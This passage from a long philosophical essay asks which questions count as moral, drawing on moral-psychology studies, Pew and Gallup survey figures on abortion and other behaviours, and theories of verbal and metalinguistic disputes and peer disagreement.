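| Philadelphia, university students | 14 | 10 |

Class made far more difference than country. The students in Recife answered more like students 7,000 kilometres away than like poorer people in their own city. Beliefs about harm do not explain the gap, since the groups saw similar amounts of harm in the stories and the gap remains in the second column. In 87% of cases, adults named no victim except perhaps the person who did the act. Haidt and colleagues point out that those acts belong to the personal domain by the domain theorists' criterion. Yet most of the poorer adults condemned the acts wherever they happened.

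The interviews also support the distinction, which came up in the example of the man who drinks alone, between thinking an act is nobody else's business and thinking it is outside morality. In 14% of the answers about these stories, people said the act was wrong everywhere but that nobody should stop or punish it.

Domain theorists object to the question about punishment, because people punish breaches of convention too. They could add that Haidt and colleagues never asked whether an authority could make the acts acceptable. Both complaints are fair, but the table reports answers to the question about the two countries, which is close to one of Turiel's own. Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues later asked about similar acts, including defecating in a Buddhist temple, with questions much closer to Turiel's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people gave the moral pattern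 of answers about many acts they had called harmless, but the question is still open because few studies have been this careful.

Some evidence also supports Turiel. The philosopher Shaun Nichols asked Americans about Bill, who spits into his glass of water at a dinner party before drinking it. They tended to say this would be wrong even if the hosts had allowed it, and Nichols concluded that disgust can make people treat a breach of manners like a moral wrong. Edward Royzman and his colleagues repeated the experiment but also asked whether Bill's action had a bad effect on anybody. 71% said it affected the other guests, and these people were more likely to say the hosts' permission made no difference. Royzman (2011) reports that in this earlier work, seeing harm predicted people's moral condemnation of spitting and of incest between siblings better than negative feelings did.

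The two sides may mean different things by harm. If a guest's nausea counts as harm, Bill has harmed someone, but then so has the man in shorts whenever he walks past someone who hates shorts. Psychologists who count more kinds of upset as harm can more easily maintain that all moral judgements are about harm, but this makes the claim less informative.

### Harm that people excuse

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, objected that almost all the evidence for Turiel's account came from harmful acts of the kind that children commit at primary school. They and a later team asked instead about acts such as whipping, slavery, wife-beating and rape. The answers often departed sharply from the moral pattern, even though these acts plainly harm someone. For instance, a person might condemn an officer who flogs a sailor today but excuse one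 who did so 300 years ago, when flogging was normal.

*Attacking The Moral/Conventional Distinction* defends Turiel with two objections. The first is that some of the stories mix moral and conventional matters, so people may let a rule about authority override a moral rule. The second is that in the stories about whipping, spanking and the abuse of prisoners, the harm was a punishment for something the victims had done wrong. Plausibly, whether a punishment is right depends on who authorized it, whereas attacking an innocent person is wrong whoever permits it.

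The point about punishment seems right, but it would not explain similar answers about slavery, since a slave has done nothing that calls for punishment. Asking about the distant past also raises a problem. Turiel held that moral rules apply to everyone in similar circumstances, and a ship in 1700 was not very similar to a ship today. A person who excuses the earlier captain may think he had no other way to keep his crew alive. She would then be making a moral judgement that takes his situation into account, even though Turiel's questions would make it look partly conventional. Stich, Fessler and Kelly respond to another set of critics in *On the Morality of Harm*.

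### How beliefs about the case change the classification

Turiel knew that the schoolyard stories were easy cases. In 1991, he published a study with Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb in which American high school and college students judged abortion, pornography, homosexuality and incest, along with killing and rape for comparison. Many of those who thought abortion was "not all right" said it harmed the unborn child. Many also condemned pornography because they thought it did harm. Students without these beliefs had less reason to condemn either.

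Turiel and his colleagues wrote that "assumptions about reality" form part of such judgements, as the belief about fish did for the Hindus in Bhubaneswar. On this view, two students can share a concern about harm and still classify abortion differently, because only one thinks there is a child to be harmed. This account is more helpful for pornography, whose effects can partly be studied, than for abortion, where the disagreement may be about moral standing, as it was with the discarded embryo.

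The students' answers about incest fit Turiel's account less well. Many said that it was wrong, that it would be wrong in other countries, and that no law could change this. These answers counted as moral judgements by the first three questions. But the students typically justified them by mentioning psychological normality, biology, religion or custom, not harm, justice or rights. Turiel and his colleagues considered calling these judgements moral, but decided to keep the word for judgements about clear cases of harm, unfairness or violated rights.

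The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this looks like a choice of terminology. Ten years earlier, however, Turiel had written with Shweder and a third colleague that the meaning of "morality" is "something discovered, not stipulated". Because the definition now determines how the case is classified, the students' answers cannot count as evidence for the definition.

People also disagree about how to classify much less contentious matters. In a conference-style poster, *Are Social Cognitive Domains "Real"?*, Darling, Luo and colleagues report that college students who sorted 64 issues, such as which friends to have, often disagreed about which category an issue belonged in. None of the six categories was a moral one, so the results do not show where students draw the line between moral and non-moral issues. But one of the poster's examples would also apply to disagreements about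 that line. People may call wearing a mask during the COVID pandemic a personal matter, on which the government has no right to make rules, if they think it protects only the wearer. Those who think it protects other people have a reason to disagree.

### Women deciding about abortion

The students in these experiments faced no consequences for how they classified an act. The psychologist Judith Smetana (1982) studied women who were deciding whether to end a pregnancy. *Moral dilemmas and abortion decision-making* (Hoggart, 2019) summarizes her finding that women who saw abortion as a moral issue about life were more likely to continue the pregnancy, while those who saw it as a personal issue were more likely to seek an abortion.

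The classification may have influenced the choice. A woman who thinks that a life is at stake has an additional reason to continue the pregnancy. The choice could also have influenced the classification, since a woman who has already decided to have an abortion may find the decision easier to live with if she regards it as a personal matter. Or something else, such as a religious upbringing, could affect both. But the classification does not dictate the choice, since a woman can think that abortion is a moral question and conclude, as Dworkin's Clara does, that she may have one.

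Smetana also argued that moral and personal reasoning remain distinct even when a woman uses both. Hoggart doubts that they can always be separated. She re-examined interviews with 47 young women in England and Wales who had ended a pregnancy between the ages of 16 and 24. Yasmeen, 16, talked mostly about her studies and plans for university, which sounds like purely personal reasoning, but she also said several times that she did not "believe in abortion", and that she had no doubts or regrets about having had one. Juliet, 19, called abortion "a horrible thing to do" and in the same sentence said it had been for the best.

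Yasmeen could mean that abortion is wrong but she was still right to put her own future first, or that it is generally wrong but was not wrong for her. An interviewer who had to classify her as either "moral" or "personal" would not record this uncertainty, which matters because Hoggart found that women with contradictory judgements had more difficulty deciding.

These interviews cannot confirm or refute Smetana's main finding because all the women interviewed had chosen abortion, so there was no comparison group. The women were also recalling a decision they had already made, and about 60% of potential participants dropped out before being interviewed. Those who felt worst about the decision may have been the least willing to talk about it.

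### Counting the people who reject the question

Surveys cover many more people in much less detail. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked American adults whether each behaviour on a list was morally acceptable, morally wrong or not a moral issue. The first three columns below give the percentages Evans and Corichi report for four of these behaviours. The last column gives the percentage who said "wrong" among those who called the behaviour acceptable or wrong.

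| Behaviour | Acceptable | Wrong | Not a moral issue | "Wrong" among those giving a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having an abortion | 21 | 47 | 31 | 69 |
| Eating meat | 41 | 4 | 54 | 9 |
| The death penalty | 38 | 34 | 26 | 47 |
| Being extremely rich | 18 | 18 | 63 | 50 |

Two newspapers reporting what Americans think about abortion could both do the arithmetic correctly and still report opposite majorities. The first counts only people who answered the question directly. Of these, 47 out of every 68 said that abortion was wrong, so the newspaper reports that 69% of Americans with a moral view condemn it. The second counts everyone who did not call abortion wrong, and reports that 52% of Americans have no moral objection to it, against 47% who do.

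Evans and Corichi count in the second way, putting both groups under the heading "not morally wrong". That heading is accurate if it means only that these people did not call abortion wrong. Saying that 52% think abortion morally acceptable would be misleading, because only 21% said so. The first newspaper's report is also misleading if it omits the 31% who rejected the question. The two ways of counting differ even more for extreme wealth. Americans who gave a verdict were evenly divided, but people who did not call it wrong outnumbered those who did by more than four to one.

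Whether to count people like Tom on Eric's side depends on what the figure is for. A politician who wants to know how many voters would condemn her for having had an abortion can reasonably add the two groups, but a philosopher who wants to know how many people have thought about the fetus and found abortion permissible cannot, since some of the 31% may believe the fetus has no moral standing and others may never have considered it.

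### When only two answers are on offer

The third group almost disappears when a pollster does not offer "not a moral issue" as an answer. Gallup asks Americans by telephone whether they personally believe that various things are morally acceptable or morally wrong. In Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), conducted in May, 49% called abortion acceptable and 41% called it wrong. Another 8% said that it depended on the situation, an answer the interviewers recorded but did not suggest. Fewer than 0.5% said that it was not a moral issue, and the figure has never been above 1% since 2001. Nearly a third of Americans gave that answer to Pew, but hardly anyone thinks of it, or insists on it, without a prompt.

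In May 2025, 49% told Gallup that abortion was acceptable, 28 points more than told Pew the same in March. The obvious explanation is that most people in Pew's third group will say "acceptable" if they have to choose. That would support counting them with Eric.

Pornography fits this explanation less well. In the Pew survey, 15% called viewing it acceptable, 52% called it wrong and 32% said it was not a moral issue. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 31% called pornography acceptable and 64% called it wrong. If everyone who answered "acceptable" or "wrong" to Pew would have given Gallup the same answer, about a third of those who said "not a moral issue" would have told Gallup it was wrong. Perhaps some of them consider pornography distasteful or unhealthy, and choose "wrong" when no other option is closer to their view. Counting everyone who said "not a moral issue" as finding it acceptable would then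 overstate how permissive Americans are.

The comparison is rough. Pew and Gallup surveyed different people, and Pew surveyed most of its respondents online. Some people may be less willing to tell an interviewer that they approve of pornography than to say so online. Gallup's margin of error for each behaviour is plus or minus five points. Opinion can also change in a year. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of the 20 behaviours fell by between six and nine points from 2025 to 2026. A better test would randomly split one sample in half and ask each half a different version of the question.

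The choice of question also affects whether a difference between groups appears to be only about the answer or partly about whether the question is moral. In the 2026 poll, 56% of women and 39% of men called abortion acceptable, according to Hogenboom-Jones in *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion*. In Pew's survey the year before, 21% of both women and men called it acceptable, but women were less likely than men to call it wrong (44% to 51%) and more likely to say that it was not a moral issue (33% to 27%).

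### "Acceptable" and "not a moral issue"

All of this assumes that people who choose "not a moral issue" mean something different from people who choose "acceptable". Pew has asked the same question about drinking alcohol three times, and Evans and Corichi give the results as percentages:

| Year | Acceptable | Wrong | Not a moral issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 31 | 13 | 55 |
| 2022 | 21 | 16 | 62 |
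| 2025 | 29 | 16 | 55 |

The share of Americans who called drinking "acceptable" fell ten points in five years and then rose eight points in three. The share who called it "not a moral issue" rose seven points and then fell by the same amount. The combined share hardly changed, at 86%, 83% and 84%. It seems more likely that many people who have no objection to drinking would be happy with either answer, and that something small determines which one they choose, such as which other behaviours are on the list, than that millions stopped thinking of drinking as a moral question and then changed their minds, though that is possible.

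The figures for abortion were much steadier. In 2017, 20% called it acceptable, 48% called it wrong and 31% said that it was not a moral issue, and no figure had moved by more than a point by 2025. Perhaps people have argued about abortion so much that they have a firmer idea of what they mean when they say it is not a moral issue. But individuals could have changed their answers without changing the totals, if as many moved from "acceptable" to "not a moral issue" as moved the other way. To find out, Pew would have to ask the same people twice, a few weeks apart.

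If many of them switched between these two answers but few switched to or from "wrong", there would be little reason to think the third group has a view about the limits of morality. This seems the most likely result for alcohol. Many of the people who call drinking "not a moral issue" would then be closer to Eric than to Tom, or would be people like Nora who had never thought about the question before being asked in a survey.

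### Twenty-five countries

Pew asked adults in 25 countries about nine behaviours in 2025. In *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026) report that the answers differed widely between countries. Abortion was morally unacceptable to 93% of adults in Indonesia, compared with 5% in Sweden. Drinking alcohol was unacceptable to 83% of Indonesians and 7% of Australians. Extramarital affairs came closest to universal condemnation, but the share who called them unacceptable still ranged from 53% in France to 92% in Indonesia and Turkey.

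Part of the variation may come from how Pew collected the answers. Its interviewers telephoned people in 13 countries, including Sweden, France and Japan, and met them face to face in 10, including Indonesia, Nigeria and India. Australians answered through a panel that combined several methods, and most Americans answered online. The American questionnaire also used "morally wrong" where the others used "morally unacceptable". Interviewers outside the United States sometimes recorded the answer "it depends on the situation", which the American results do not include.

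These differences could easily account for a gap of a few points between two countries, but hardly for the gap between Sweden and Indonesia. They are a particular problem for the third answer, "not a moral issue", because whether people choose it seems to depend on how a pollster presents it. A person who can see it on a screen may be more likely to pick it than one who has to remember it from a list read aloud.

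The most prominent results also obscure the distinction. Pew Research Center's summary table gives only the percentage in each country who called each behaviour unacceptable. From 2013 to 2025, the share of Kenyans who said this about divorce fell from 59% to 30%. Some Kenyans may have decided that divorce was morally permissible, while others may have stopped thinking of marriage as a moral matter. Either change would lower the figure by the same amount. Where the report does separate the answers, the most common one is sometimes that the behaviour is not a moral issue. In Australia, 43% said this about gambling, while 33% called it unacceptable and 25% acceptable.

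### What a majority cannot settle

Fifty-four percent of Americans agree with Tom about meat. This is some evidence of how people use the word "moral", though the answers about alcohol suggest that it is weak evidence, and it does not show whether the suffering of pigs counts morally. Similarly, a survey in a slave-owning town might have found that most free inhabitants considered slavery a question of property, not morals. That result would have been evidence of what they thought, and perhaps of why so few of them objected, but not of whether they were right.

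Letting the majority decide which questions are moral would also put the boundary in odd places. Drinking a glass of wine would be a moral matter in Indonesia, where most people condemn it, but not in the United States, where most people say it is not a moral issue. A relativist could accept this. Anyone else would want a better explanation for the difference than that more people in Indonesia think drinking is a moral matter.

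Even careful psychological experiments cannot settle which questions are moral. If Turiel was right that people everywhere reserve a special kind of condemnation for acts they believe to be harmful, we would still not know whose harm ought to count. Nor would we know whether people are right to reserve it for harm, or whether the poorer residents of Recife understood something about the dead dog that the students had missed.

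The evidence can still help in an argument by showing people what they already believe. In one of Shweder's stories, a man walks up to a dog sleeping in the road and kicks it. The Hindus and the Americans disagreed about the widow and the chicken, but both groups treated the kick as a moral wrong. If Tom agrees with them, he already thinks an animal's pain can raise a moral question.

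## What the two sides dispute and what could settle it

An impatient listener might say that Tom and Jane disagree only about the word "moral", which he may use more narrowly than she does. If so, clarifying what each of them means by the word would help them more than arguing about pigs.

### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means. His main example, from William James, is a dispute over whether a man goes round a squirrel when he runs round a tree and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who know where the man and the squirrel went have only the meaning of "go round" left to argue about.

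People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word, so Chalmers offers a test that doesn't require them to:

1. Ban the suspect word, along with its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, and whose truth or falsity would help to settle the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it probably was.

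Two jurors who disagree about whether the defendant is a murderer may, once they stop using the word "murderer", still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim. Two astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find, once they stop using the word "planet", that they agree about its size, its orbit and everything else. The result depends on who is arguing, since another pair of astronomers might use the same words about Pluto and turn out to disagree about its orbit.

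Table manners are a good case for the test. A guest answers messages on his phone all through dinner. On the way home, Beth calls this a moral failing, and her sister Anna says it was only bad manners. They agree to stop using "moral" and "ethical" and to ask other questions. Both think he was inconsiderate to the cook and that an apology would be nice. They also agree that it wouldn't have mattered among friends who all do it, and that they wouldn't trust him any less with a secret. If they keep agreeing like this, their dispute was about the word "moral".

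Chalmers has a version of the test for cases where each side can offer a definition. Let "moral-1" mean "concerning how we treat other people" and "moral-2" mean "serious enough to count against someone's character". The sisters can agree that what the guest did was a moral-1 matter but not a moral-2 one. Chalmers thinks that in such cases the remaining question, whether it was *really* a moral matter, is unimportant unless one is interested in the word itself.

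Whether to call something "moral" sometimes matters in practice. A school might excuse pupils from dissecting a frog if they have a moral objection, but not if they find it disgusting. If a boy's reluctance is a borderline case, his teachers may agree about everything he feels and believes but still have to decide whether to call his objection moral, because the rule uses that word. Chalmers makes the same point about laws and contracts, and about words such as "torture" that affect how people regard an act.

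The test gives a different result when the sisters talk about their cousin, who has just ended a pregnancy. Anna says abortion is a personal matter, not a moral one. Beth says it is a moral matter, though she thinks it is often permissible. They ban "moral" again, and this time "personal" as well. They agree that nobody should have stopped their cousin. But Beth thinks a close friend could fairly criticize the cousin if she had ended the pregnancy only to avoid postponing a holiday, and Anna thinks nobody could fairly criticize her, whatever her reason. Another pair of sisters might also disagree about interference, such as whether the state may make a woman wait a week. These disagreements do not depend on the banned words.

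Beth and Anna might extend the test by also banning "fairly", "may" and "should". They could then describe what the cousin did and how her friends reacted, but not what they disagree about. Chalmers makes an exception for such cases. Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, dispute whether an act is right. We can ban "right", then "ought", then every other moral word, until neither of them can state the disagreement. Chalmers thinks they have then run out of vocabulary, not that they agree. He calls this a bedrock dispute, one about a concept so basic that no simpler terms would make it clearer.

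Chalmers warns that people can rarely claim to have reached bedrock. Claiming it is plausible for "ought" but not for "moral" as a label for a kind of question, because the sisters could say what was at stake without the label. He admits that some philosophers would deny that any concepts are basic in this way. On their view, "ought" and "fair" belong to a web of related words. Each can be used to explain the other, and neither is more basic. The sisters would still have a real disagreement on that view.

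Tom and Jane pass the test easily. Jane can say, without using the word "moral", that the pig's suffering is a reason for Tom not to order the pork, and Tom will deny it. Tom and Eric are a harder case. If Eric thinks that the suffering counts but that good farms cause very little of it, he and Tom disagree about whether it is worth paying more, for the pig's sake, for pork from a better farm. If Eric thinks, as Tom does, that a pig's suffering counts for nothing, they may disagree only about whether to call that opinion moral.

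### Arguing over how to use a word

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, think that people can really disagree even when they mean different things by the word they are arguing over. Suppose Oscar and Callie have both tasted the chilli they are making. Oscar says it is spicy, and Callie says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about the taste, and no fact settles exactly how hot food must be to count as spicy. According to Plunkett and Sundell, each is recommending a standard for using the word. The recommendation matters because cooks who agree to call a dish spicy usually stop adding chilli. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, which is a debate about how to use a word in which people use the word rather than talk about it.

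They extend the idea to words whose meaning seems more fixed. In a sports radio debate about the greatest athletes of the twentieth century, callers who all knew how fast the racehorse Secretariat had run argued over whether he was an athlete. Similarly, one speaker may say that waterboarding is torture and another that it is not. The first uses the United Nations definition, which covers any severe suffering inflicted to punish or to get information. The second uses a definition the US Justice Department formerly used, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. Each speaker says something true in his own sense of the word. But they are discussing how to treat prisoners, and using the narrower definition in that discussion conveys that waterboarding is acceptable.

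The sisters' argument about their cousin fits this pattern quite well. Perhaps Anna uses "moral" for matters that other people are entitled to comment on, while Beth uses it for any decision with more at stake than the agent's own interests. If so, both are saying something true. They keep arguing because in their family, calling a decision "moral" invites people to ask for reasons and pass judgement, much as calling the chilli "spicy" is a way of telling the cooks to stop adding spice.

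One objection to this kind of analysis is that it changes the subject. In *Moral Disagreement and the Question Under Discussion*, Björkholm (2025) reports Herman Cappelen's argument that people who disagree about whether abortion is wrong are talking about abortion, not negotiating the meaning of "wrong". This objection seems good where both sides agree that the question is moral, but it has less force in the sisters' case, because they are arguing about whether the word "moral" applies.

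Suppose, though, that Beth stops using the word "moral" and agrees to call abortion "a serious personal matter." The sisters would still disagree, because Beth thinks a friend could criticize a woman whose reason for having an abortion was trivial, and Anna thinks such criticism would be inappropriate. Their dispute is therefore not only about how to use the word.

Plunkett and Sundell reply by distinguishing the topic of a dispute from the motive for having it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy, but their topic is still Subarus. Similarly, the sisters could be arguing about how to use "moral" because they disagree about when people may criticize each other. The distinction is sound, but it means that settling the topic can leave the more important disagreement unresolved. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't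 Do*, goes further, arguing that negotiations over how to use a word are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The sisters' case shows why they are not necessary, since the dispute continues after the negotiation ends.

### Whether both sides have accepted the question

Björkholm, who defends contextualism, looks for the disagreement in the question that people are trying to answer together. Contextualism is the view that what "wrong" refers to depends on the standards of the speaker or the speaker's society. Contextualists have trouble explaining why a conservative who says abortion is wrong disagrees with a progressive who says it isn't. If the conservative means that abortion has one property, and the progressive means that it lacks a different one, they can both be right. They would seem to be talking past each other, like one person who says Jim is tall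 for a twelve-year-old and another who says he isn't tall for a grown man.

Björkholm borrows a model from linguistics in which the people in a conversation share a list of questions that they have agreed to resolve. Each question comes with a set of possible answers. "Did Ukraine win Eurovision?" has one answer under "yes" and one under "no". When two people know that they have different moral standards, the question "Is abortion wrong?" is what she calls opaque, and has several answers under each heading:

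| Whose standard | Answer under "yes" | Answer under "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The conservative's | It has property F | It lacks property F |
| The progressive's | It has property G | It lacks property G |
| Somebody else's | It has property H | It lacks property H |

The conservative offers the first answer in the "yes" column, and the progressive offers the second in the "no" column. The two answers are consistent, but the two people disagree in that neither accepts the other's answer as settling their common question. The argument about Jim is different because the speakers only think they share a question. They can stop arguing once they notice they had different questions in mind.

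Björkholm's account requires both sides to accept the question, and Anna does not. When Beth asks whether it was wrong of their cousin to have an abortion, Anna says that it isn't a moral decision, which is different from answering "no". Strictly, then, the account implies that the sisters have nothing to disagree about, even though they have been arguing all evening.

Björkholm's model can still describe Beth and Anna's disagreement, with a small addition. The model allows people to raise a further question because its answer bears on the first. Someone who wants to know who won Eurovision may ask whether France competed this year, since only a country that competed can have won. "Is this open to moral assessment at all?" could play the same part for Beth and Anna, who both accept that question but give opposite answers. If Anna persuaded Beth that the answer was no, they would drop the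 question about wrongness without answering it, just as people stop asking whether France won once they learn that it didn't compete.

The model also explains what goes wrong when Tom says "it's fine" to keep the peace at dinner. Jane thinks they share a question and that he has answered it, while he thinks he has avoided it. Björkholm, following the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, calls a conversation defective when its participants make different assumptions about what they have accepted.

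Björkholm also explains why people try to agree on one answer when several could be true. She thinks questions about right and wrong serve a broader practical question about what to do. Tom can refuse to discuss whether eating meat is wrong, but if he and Jane are cooking for the same guests, he can't avoid deciding what to cook. They will disagree about that, and his refusal affects the argument because it removes the pig from the things to take into account.

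### Seeing different things

So far, Beth and Anna have shared a description of what happened and differed over a word or a question. The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought moral differences often begin earlier. In "Vision and Choice in Morality" (1956), she objected to philosophers who supposed that everyone sees the same facts and then chooses what to value, because people can also differ in the concepts through which they see a situation. She wrote that ethical theory "should remain at the level of differences" and not look for a single form behind them (quoted in Banicki 2023).

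Her best-known example is a mother-in-law who behaves perfectly towards her son's wife but privately finds her common, noisy and childish. The older woman wonders whether she is being snobbish or jealous, and looks again. Over time she comes to see the girl as unaffected, cheerful and youthful. The girl may not have changed, and the mother-in-law's behaviour hasn't, so a philosopher who looked only at what the older woman chose to do would miss the change in how she sees the girl.

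Cora Diamond, an American philosopher, has developed this side of Murdoch's work. In *The Elusiveness of the Ethical*, Lovibond (2020) says that Diamond treats Murdoch as an ally against a "departmental" conception of morality. On that conception, morality has its own subject matter, so we can ask whether a question belongs to it. For Diamond and Murdoch, moral thought may show in how someone describes a neighbour or tells a joke, even when no question of right or wrong arises.

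The Scottish sprinter Eric Liddell was one of the favourites for the 100 metres at the 1924 Paris Olympics, but the heats were on a Sunday. Liddell was a devout Christian who kept Sunday as a day of worship and rest, so he would not run. He entered the 400 metres instead and won it. He does not seem to have criticized team-mates who competed on Sundays.

A team official who treated Liddell's refusal to run that day as a preference, like a dislike of running in the rain, would probably try to find him something he wanted more. The official might remind him of the medal or offer him a lighter week of training. Someone with a preference can weigh such offers, but Liddell would think the official had misunderstood him. The official sees the day as a date on the timetable, but Liddell believes it belongs to God, so the size of the prize doesn't matter to him.

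They don't seem to be negotiating over a word, since neither cares whether the refusal is called "moral" or "religious". Plunkett and Sundell could say that the two are negotiating over "preference", because a team will usually overrule a preference but accommodate a conviction. That is true once they start arguing about labels, but it doesn't explain why the official used the word "preference" in the first place.

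Björkholm's model captures the practical side of the case. Both men want to settle who will run for Britain on Sunday, and they disagree about that. But if Liddell had no complaint against the others, it is not obvious that he was asking whether it is wrong to run on a Sunday. He may just have been unable to see himself doing it. MacIntyre's pacifist, who would not fight but refused to condemn soldiers, was in a similar position.

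Murdoch's account fits this case best. The official will not understand Liddell's refusal until he has some grasp of what a holy day is, which he could gain without believing in God. The case also shows a limit of Chalmers's test. Liddell can still explain himself without the word "moral", but if we also ban "holy", "Sabbath" and "the Lord's Day" in search of neutral terms, he can only describe the race as the official does, as one that happens to be on a Sunday.

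Anna and Beth may differ in this way too. When Beth thinks about the pregnancy, she thinks of someone who was on the way. Anna thinks of her cousin at twenty-three, frightened, with one year left of her degree. Each could accept the other's description as accurate and still think it left out the most important thing.

Murdoch's approach risks making every way of seeing look equally good. A slave-owner also saw the people in his fields through concepts, including "property". Murdoch did not think all visions were equal, which is why the mother-in-law has to ask whether jealousy is distorting hers. But to show that the slave-owner saw badly, rather than just differently, we have to say what he missed, and that will be a moral criticism.

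### What Tom should do to Jane's confidence

Jane may find it unsettling that a thoughtful person like Tom disagrees with her, whatever the disagreement is about. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, examines how learning of such disagreement should affect our moral beliefs. In her leading example, friends are splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each person owes $35, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $40. It seems that neither should keep believing her own figure until they have checked.

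Conciliationism generalizes from this. An epistemic peer on some question is, roughly, someone as likely as you are to get it right. On Cosker-Rowland's version, you should suspend belief in a claim, other things equal, if you ought to think that your peers are substantially divided over it and about as confident as you are. She counts any split from about 40/60 to 60/40 as substantial. If nineteen out of twenty friends had arrived at $35, the one who arrived at $40 would probably have made a mistake, and the others could keep their belief.

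Some philosophers think that moral beliefs are exempt from conciliationism. One argument is that if we took our moral opinions from other people, we would not understand why right acts are right. Cosker-Rowland replies that conciliationism only tells us to become less confident, which can be the first step towards understanding the matter better. Kieran Setiya argues differently, imagining a community as intelligent and well informed as we are that believes in brutally killing the innocent for the pleasure of the many. He thinks we should condemn these people rather than move towards their view. Many people will agree, but the example does little to reassure Jane, since neither Eric nor Tom is a moral monster.

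Under conciliationism, if Eric is Jane's peer, she should become much less sure that eating meat is wrong. How she should respond to Tom is less clear. Suppose a third friend at the restaurant says, "Nobody owes anything. Sam paid on his way out." He has not done the sum, so his reliability depends on whether he could have seen Sam at the till, not on his skill at arithmetic. Someone can be your peer on the sum but not on whether Sam paid, or the reverse. Similarly, Jane might trust Tom's judgement about lying or promises, which he accepts raise moral questions, and still wonder how reliably he judges which topics raise them.

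She has at least three options. She could count Tom as one more person who denies that eating meat is wrong, since he does deny it. But people who reject a question can then tip the balance on an answer they never considered. By Cosker-Rowland's measure, Pew's figures for abortion show a substantial division if we count everyone who did not call it wrong, and not if we count only those who gave a verdict. (This supposes that the people in the survey are one another's peers, which is a lot to suppose.)

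Jane could also refuse to treat Tom as a peer, because a man who can't see the question is badly placed to answer it, just as a colour-blind man is badly placed to choose between two shades of green. But Tom can say the same about her. The man who thinks it immoral for adults to wear shorts also believes he sees a question that others miss. Jane needs evidence that Tom is unreliable besides his disagreement with her. It would be evidence, for example, if he had never looked into how farmers keep pigs, or if he dropped his view whenever the animal was a dog.

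The remaining option is for Jane to split her confidence between three possibilities, not two. Suppose that she begins 90% confident that eating meat is wrong, gives 8% to its being permitted, and gives 2% to its not being a moral question. Eric's figures are 10%, 88% and 2%, and Tom's are 6%, 4% and 90%. If Jane goes halfway towards one man or the other by averaging his figures with hers, she gets these results, in percentages:

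| Jane's confidence | Wrong | Permitted | Not a moral question | Wrong, if it is a moral question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 8 | 2 | 92 |
| After moving halfway to Eric | 50 | 48 | 2 | 51 |
| After moving halfway to Tom | 48 | 6 | 46 | 89 |

The last column divides the figure for "wrong" by the total for "wrong" and "permitted". Either man would lower her confidence that eating meat is wrong to about a half. Eric would do this by making her doubt her verdict. Tom would make her doubt that the question is moral, while leaving her almost as sure as before that eating meat is wrong *if* the question is a moral one. She might therefore respond to Eric by looking again at how much pigs suffer on good farms and how much weight that has against the pleasure of eating them, but she should respond to Tom by asking why she thinks a pig's suffering counts at all.

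Averaging is only one way to compromise, and the table treats "permitted" and "not a moral question" as mutually exclusive. If Scheffler is right that every voluntary act is open to moral assessment, Tom's 90% belongs under "permitted", and Jane should respond to him much as she does to Eric. Nora has no opinion about meat for Jane to average with her own. Jane would be mistaken to take the silence of many people like Nora as a sign that they had considered the matter and found nothing wrong.

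### Living with people who disagree

Seeing an issue as moral seems to make people less tolerant of those who disagree with them. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues reported in 2005 that people who held an opinion as a matter of moral conviction were less willing to have someone with the opposite opinion as a friend, or even as the owner of a shop they used, and chose to sit further away from that person. This was true even after the researchers accounted for how strongly people held their opinions. Groups whose members disagreed on such an issue were also less cooperative and found it harder to agree on a procedure for settling it. In 2008, Jennifer Wright and her colleagues asked people which issues they considered moral, and again found that people were less tolerant of disagreement about those issues.

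Researchers can't assign convictions to people at random, so some other difference between those who moralize an issue and those who don't could explain part of the result. The studies also concern how people regard their own opinions. They suggest that Jane will be cooler towards Eric than if they disagreed about films, but they don't show whether she would find Tom easier or harder to live with than Eric. She might think better of Tom for overlooking something than of Eric for considering it and being unmoved, or she might find Tom's refusal even to discuss the matter more insulting.

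A scope disagreement can also leave the two sides unequally tolerant, since the side that thinks the question is personal might be expected not to mind what others think. Beth thinks abortion is a moral matter, so she may be cool towards people who take it lightly. Anna thinks it is personal, but she may be as intolerant of Beth's remarks as Beth is of their cousin's reasons, because she has a moral conviction that nobody should criticize a woman for having an abortion.

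### What could move them

Miranda Vilchis recommends separating disputes about terms, about concepts and about what exists. People waste less time when they can tell which kind they are having. A similar separation applies here, though one conversation can contain several kinds of dispute.

New facts will help when the person who denies that a question is moral would agree that it is if the facts were different. The gardener, for example, might put down his kettle after reading a good study of pain in insects. Agreeing on how to use the disputed word will help if the two sides would have nothing left to argue about without it, as with the guest and his phone. If the word appears in a rule, as at the school with the frogs, someone with authority over the rule may simply have to decide. Liddell's official first needs to learn what Sunday means to Liddell, and talking with Liddell or spending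 a morning in his church would probably help him more than a definition.

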